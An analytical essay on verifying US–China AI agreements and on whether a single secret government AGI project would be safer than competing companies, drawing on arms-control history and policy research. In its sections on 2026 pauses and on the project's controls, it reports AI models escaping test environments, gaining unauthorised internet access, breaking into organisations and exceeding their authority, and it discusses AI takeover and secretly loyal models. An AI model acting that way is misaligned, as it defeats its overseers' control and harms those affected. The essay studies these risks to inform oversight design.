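The 1963 talks on nuclear testing ran into the same problem. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all tests, but instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would spy and would accept no more than three. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside.

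Satellites made missile agreements easier because they let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile silos and submarine launch tubes, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted more to each missile. A limit on AI chips might similarly push developers to compete harder on better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

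By 1987 the superpowers were willing to allow closer inspection. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and American inspectors moved in beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk because it still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The inspectors could X-ray part of a container as it left the site, which showed them which missile was inside without revealing its whole design.

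Biological weapons offer few such compromises. A fermenter used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a factory can destroy a small illegal stock before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would need to examine cultures, records and production methods, which could expose trade secrets and a country's defences against disease. The 1972 ban therefore had no inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add some, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets.

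The right to inspect isn't always enough. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that no such inspection has ever taken place.

### What inspectors could learn about AI

AI resembles missiles in that large data centres are visible from space, but it resembles biology in that the same chips can serve customers or train a weapon.

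New chips are the easiest part to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential manufacturing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Finding the existing chips is harder. The data centres Epoch AI had located hold only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

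Hidden sites will also get easier to run. Each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work for the same electricity, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues for five years, a site as powerful as a 10-megawatt data centre today will need only about 1 megawatt, well below the size at which satellite searches have worked. A builder could also disguise it as an ordinary industrial building, which *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers easier than hiding it underground.

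How much an inspection would expose depends on what the inspectors need to know:

| Question about a rival | Possible check | What the check might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a large data centre? | Satellites, electricity use, chip sales | Little that is secret |
| Are the chips switched off? | Inspectors, cameras, power meters | The building and its security |
| Are the chips training a banned model? | Monitoring the chips, rerunning some of the work | Training methods and other users' data |
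| Is the finished model aligned? | Testing the model and studying its training | Its capabilities and how its makers built it |

A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on how states use their chips, because a switched-off chip reveals no training methods. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the reliable fallback if other checks fail. Alignment would be the hardest to verify. Missile inspectors can measure physical objects, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method can yet detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens.

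Even a state's AI capability is hard to judge from outside. Missy Cummings, an engineer whose work the *Bulletin* article describes, warns that a state could easily fake an advance in AI and prompt others to spend heavily to match it. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had a similar effect until satellites exposed them, but satellites cannot expose false claims about software.

Researchers disagree about whether these difficulties rule out an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because armies and businesses use the same models and inspectors would have to see a great deal. It gives an agreement covering only superintelligence a better chance. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study appears in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), thinks verifying an AI agreement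 might become as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

A secret military programme would make either kind of agreement harder. Inspectors could visit a company's data centre without seeing much of military value. If the army owned the site, its computers might also hold war plans and intelligence reports, so the state would have good reason to keep inspectors out even if it were complying with the agreement.

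### How long could a pause hold?

An AI agreement could also weaken with age. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months behind. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that kept to the pause. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

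In Gan's example, each country gains enough from the pause to pay for the necessary monitoring for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which would need much better terms. Capping the number of chips might help, because growth in that number shortens the warning time.

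These numbers are illustrative, and Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the danger of exposing military secrets. If Coe and Vaynman are right about that danger, two secret programmes might refuse an agreement even if, according to the model, they have the resources to monitor it.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Gan found that the pause could last more than 25 months if each country also did safety research that the other could verify. But some safety research would expose secrets or help a rival build stronger systems.

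Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of work and judged two of them easier to share: research on verification, such as ways to prove how much computing power a training run used, and common procedures, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one. Such procedures mostly contain what both sides already know.

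Bucknall and colleagues expect more risk from shared software and computing facilities, which a rival could use to improve its own models, and from joint testing. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, for example, may reveal what the testers know about those weapons. Even verification research has risks, because a state could hide a flaw in a jointly built monitoring device and later use it to cheat. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

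Secret programmes have cooperated in this way before. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea of permissive action links (locks on nuclear weapons) with the Soviet Union, because locks on Soviet bombs made Americans safer too. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the bombs worked. In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped both governments agree on how to verify a limit on underground tests.

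An AI programme could share, on similar terms, a method for proving that its chips are off. But the Americans and Soviets each knew that the other had a weapons programme. If an AI programme's existence were secret, its scientists could not openly meet their counterparts.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken modest first steps. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

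On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described plans for the United States and China to alert each other directly to serious incidents and share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alerts are the easier kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues identified, while sharing testing practice is closer to the harder kind. The White House had not published its own testing framework by September, so it may not share much about testing with Beijing.

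After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

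Neither satellites nor chip counts could show whether a person had approved a military decision, so the promise of human approval is easy to make and gives a suspicious rival little reassurance. The two governments have announced no inspections and no limit on how capable their systems may become. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

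A channel for reporting accidents could still be useful. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental nuclear detonation, without having to open their laboratories. A government could make the same promise about a military AI programme if its rival already knew the programme existed. If the programme were secret, the government would have to choose during an accident between warning its rival and continuing to deny that the programme existed.

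## Would one secret government project be safer than competing companies?

An agreement between the US and China would still leave American companies racing each other. The US government could end that race by merging the companies' work into one project under its control. The project would not have to be secret, but its best-known supporter expects secrecy because his main aim is to keep the model from foreign spies.

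### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a government AGI project in "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of it would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies could work for the government as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be owned by it.

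His main reason is theft. He thinks no private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights if Chinese intelligence made that its highest priority. Good protection would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, and a company would need the government's help with all three. A rival that stole the weights could run the model with fewer precautions, in which case the American developers' caution would have achieved little.

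A secure lead would also give the project time. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders who get ambiguous results from their alignment tests and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A company that waited might fall behind another American company. A single project would have only foreign rivals, so it could "spend some of our lead" on safety.

A developer can delay without losing first place only for as long as its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the best American company is 2 months ahead of the next one and 12 months ahead of China:

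| Situation | Nearest rival | Delay the leader can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Competing American companies | Another American company | 2 months |
| One American project that keeps its secrets | China | 12 months |
| One project, but China speeds up and halves the gap | China | 6 months |
| One project, but China steals its latest model | China | Almost none |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a merger could gain a lot of time if security held and China did not react strongly. The project's leaders would still have to choose to use that time for safety.

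Aschenbrenner also thinks elected governments, rather than chief executives, should command something as powerful as superintelligence. He argues that American courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the armed forces, and that special arrangements for governing AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and saw him return within days.

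Aschenbrenner is less sure that the government would do the job well. In the early days of the atomic project, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and Leo Szilard believed their slowness delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner also doesn't want to repeat the secrecy that hid the project from most of Congress and the vice president, and suggests that the Senate should confirm an AI project's key officials. He mainly argues that a government project is coming whether or not people like it, so he would rather it started early, before spies had taken the secrets.

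### What the China commission asked for

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, called for a new Manhattan Project. Its top recommendation was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recounts. The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence rules. Several companies could have shared that money, so the commission was not clearly asking for a single project, or for a secret one.

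The commission also had a different aim from Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead partly so that the project could slow down later. A programme set up to race would have no obvious point to stop. AI Frontiers warns that although the atomic bomb gave the United States great influence, the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

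In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. But his department's Genesis Mission was much looser than the Manhattan Project, and the AI companies remained separate.

### Racing at home and racing with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note, compares having one Western project with having several. They think a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but expect the benefit to be smaller than it first seems, because teams inside the project might still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them.

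Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in their competitors' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A secret project would have no domestic competitors to expose its mistakes and perhaps no customers to reassure.

A single project could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips should speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would let it slow down near the end. But bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could reduce that gain. China might also merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off their supply of chips.

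Hadshar and Davidson also argue that if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. This is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's plan, because the fear that led Congress to fund the project would also discourage the president from pausing it.

### Is one project harder to steal from?

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them. It would also be a more tempting target, and a rival might attack early, before the defences were ready. If the project grew very large, its many staff and buildings would give spies more ways in. Forethought therefore expects such a project to be better at keeping a model from terrorists and small states than from China, which has great skill and a strong motive.

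Hadshar and Davidson think the government could protect several companies well enough by helping them or setting high standards. Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and each project adds people who might leak secrets or spy.

Suppose each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of having its model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A single project with a 40% chance of theft, twice that of any one company, would still have a lower overall risk. To get the overall risk for five companies down to 40%, the government would have to cut each company's risk to about 10%.

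This calculation is somewhat unfair to the companies, because it treats every theft as equally harmful. A thief who broke into the weakest company might get a model well behind the best one, while a thief who broke into the single project would get the best model. A government that could not protect all five companies might protect only the two or three most advanced.

### Who would control the project?

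Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one company and no Western rival with comparable systems. It would work more closely with the president than several companies could, if only because a president has limited time. People outside the project would probably get weaker AI, since the project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors.

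A single government project could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Someone inside the project might train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and there would be fewer independent experts to notice. Secrecy would add to the danger, since Congress, the courts and journalists cannot easily object to something they do not know about.

Such an AI might count as aligned, like the drone boat that obeys an order to fire on survivors. A single project could therefore improve the odds of alignment and still lead to a terrible outcome.

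Congress could write limits into the project's design. For example, it could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, restrict the project's political spending, and require it to disclose its capabilities. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these limits would last. A government that controls the only advanced AI could change its own rules, whereas a company that stops serving its customers may lose them to a competitor.

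Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this danger. Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure, and say they could be wrong if China is unable to speed up much, if regulation of separate companies fails, or if someone finds a reliable way to limit the project's power. They think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

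Critics also question this comparison of AI takeover with dictatorship. If a misaligned AI is much more likely to take over than a group of people, reducing the first danger could justify some increase in the second. Suppose a single project cuts the chance of AI takeover from 30% to 20%, as in the earlier invented example of a secret programme replacing a race, but raises the chance of dictatorship from 3% to 10%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project is worthwhile, because the risk of AI takeover falls by 10 percentage points while the risk of dictatorship rises by 7.

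Now suppose the chance of AI takeover starts at only 6%, and the project again cuts it by a third. The project then lowers the chance of takeover by 2 percentage points but still raises the chance of dictatorship by 7, so it is worthwhile only if takeover is more than 3.5 times as bad as dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the danger from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. People who share all their other views but think alignment is harder could therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

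### Can competing companies slow down?

The argument for a single project assumes that companies cannot afford to slow down. In 2026 two of them did, several times:

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, reported in August | Training in its riskier practice environments | Several weeks |
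| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after its models broke into three organisations during faulty tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

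OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

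The eleven-day pause was long enough to repair software, but these repairs mainly make it harder for a model to escape and do little about what caused the attempt. If alignment needs months or years of extra research, pauses of this length will be too short.

They were also cheap. If 200,000 chips had stood idle for 11 days at a rental price of $2 an hour each, that would have wasted about $106 million. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's revenue was running near $70 billion a year, or about $2.1 billion every 11 days. The company could also keep selling the models it had already released.

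The loss of progress was small too. Anthropic estimated in June that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an 11-day delay shortens the tasks a company's model can handle by about 6%. The three-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would shorten them by about 40%, which a competitor's customers would notice.

Shelving a finished model probably hurt OpenAI more. In early September, its GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an Anthropic model on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. On 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index by the end of the month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted early access.

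OpenAI's rivals therefore did not stop when it did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to coordinate its pace. Both Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expressed support, but no joint pause followed. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but suggested the whole industry did not need to slow down.

Competition had already weakened one company's promises. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Companies did stop for a few weeks in 2026 after something went wrong, but that gives little reason to expect one of them to pause for long on its own. A law that bound every company at once could remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing without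 combining their work into one government project.

### Would a government slow down?

Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the government being willing to wait. On 26 September, President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, while OpenAI's training was still paused, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That month, some of the leading companies were asking for more caution than the president wanted.

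A president who refuses to slow private companies might still pause a state project, because one order could stop a government training run, while stopping the companies might require a new law and would anger investors. A later president might also be more cautious. But Trump's position fits what his officials have said about speed, and he or someone who shares his view would be in charge of any project that began soon.

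The leaders of a secret project would also be under less pressure to stop. By August, Hugging Face and newspaper readers knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped, and OpenAI had customers to reassure. If agents escaped from a classified project, its leaders might be the only people who knew. They wouldn't lose sales by pausing, but they would also have little reason to fear embarrassment if they carried on.

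Military owners might also keep some discoveries secret that a company would disclose. During the September pause, OpenAI's testing led to the discovery of a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and it lets them keep some secret for use in spying, much as the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis.

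### How to build brakes into the project

If a government created a single project, its rules might matter more than its leaders' promises. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposed rules for such a project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), without taking a position on whether it would be a good idea. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not say how many experts she interviewed or which of them supported each proposal, so the paper is better evidence of what could be done than of how widely experts agree.

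The paper announces four priorities but describes three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay able to abandon the race, and plan from the start for what happens after it builds AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse then recommends seven features, which secrecy would affect differently:

| Feature | What it would do | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings from technical staff to leaders quickly | Staff whose leaders ignore them cannot go to the public |
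| Pause protocols | Let any technician stop a dangerous training run | Small, if leaders follow the rules |
| Board oversight | Require independent experts to approve risky steps | Few qualified people have clearances |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the chance of disaster | Outsiders cannot check the auditors |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for crises | A hidden project cannot tell a rival it has paused |
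| Verification project | Develop ways to check an international agreement | Small, if the work stays outside the secret core |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI systems that do research | Few cleared people can review their work |

Under the pause rules, a junior employee who saw a dangerous sign could stop training by contacting one designated person. That person would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee's team would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to halt a production line. A saboteur could abuse the rule but could not delay the project for long.

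Secrecy need not slow urgent warnings either. American agencies have had a system for sending critical intelligence to the president since 1959, and in its first year it cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. It is harder to deal with leaders who read a warning and dismiss it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal process for resolving disagreements, in which a representative can argue a worried employee's case without naming them. She also wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, because it is hard to prove in advance that an AI system is a "substantial and specific danger".

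The board would be the strongest check. Its technical experts would examine a safety case before and after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. The project could continue only if well over half the members agreed. One precedent for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five members who need Senate approval, no more than three of whom may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the AI board's decisions binding.

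Such a board could work in secret, as the outside reviewers of the nuclear arsenal did, but it would be hard to staff because many of the best-qualified people would already work for the project. The project's managers might also remove a troublesome member by withdrawing their clearance. Congress could reduce that risk by letting members keep their clearances until their terms ended, unless a court agreed to revoke the clearances earlier.

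The audit team could publish parts of its reports. The Pentagon's inspector general already sends Congress a report every six months, and the department must publish it within 60 days, except for material whose release would harm national security. A special inspector general who understood AI could do the same for the project. Readers would still have to trust that officials had not removed embarrassing test results along with the military secrets.

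Automated research would make all of these checks harder. If AI systems made research 30 times as fast, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a limit on how much the project may speed up. A secret project with a small staff would reach that limit sooner, or the people running it would be tempted to let AI systems do the reviewing too.

Some of the features would work better in a single project than in competing companies. The project could set one standard for when to stop, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. It could also more easily keep the analysts who study China separate from the people building AGI, so that nobody could exaggerate the threat to get a bigger budget. If the project has to pause, the plan is to tell China, show it the evidence and propose an agreement.

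Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model far more advanced than today's. If the board followed its rules, it would have to stop the project until researchers could write one. She accepts this and says the project should prepare for such a pause. A president who had founded the project to reach AGI before China would probably be less willing to accept a pause, and might ask Congress to weaken the board.

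### Is the Manhattan Project the right model?

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, criticised the comparison in War on the Rocks in September 2026 but found it useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She thinks both arrangements give one person too much responsibility.

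But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch. Company executives answer mainly to investors. Aschenbrenner uses a similar contrast to argue for a government project, while Gibbons concludes that every developer needs oversight and regulation. Secrecy would weaken these checks on the president, since Congress cannot impeach him over a decision it does not know about.

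Gibbons also points out that governments keep nuclear weapons under guard, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as possible. A secret project would avoid this problem because it would not need to release anything, but its agents could still escape during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July. Gibbons wants stricter test environments, and perhaps delays in releasing more capable models and strict limits on AI that improves itself. She wants the government to use that time to prepare for the dangers.

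Other critics reject the comparison with the atomic bomb project for different reasons. CNAS (2025) argues that developing AI, unlike building a bomb, has no clear endpoint. If that is right, a government AI project might keep its emergency powers for decades, since no single test would show that its work was finished. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. With AI, the government would have to take over work that companies began and rely on their staff to explain it.

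In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues more broadly that people often choose historical comparisons that comfort them. The nuclear arms race is reassuring because the world survived it, but that is weak evidence about whether the world would survive a race to AGI.

Lilian Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, prefers the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read human DNA, as a model for AI. From 1996 its laboratories aimed to publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours, so a large government-backed project can be open. But openness did not prevent a race. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to finish first, using the public data along with its own, and the public project brought its deadline forward by two years. China could likewise use the published work of an open American AI project to try to overtake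 it.
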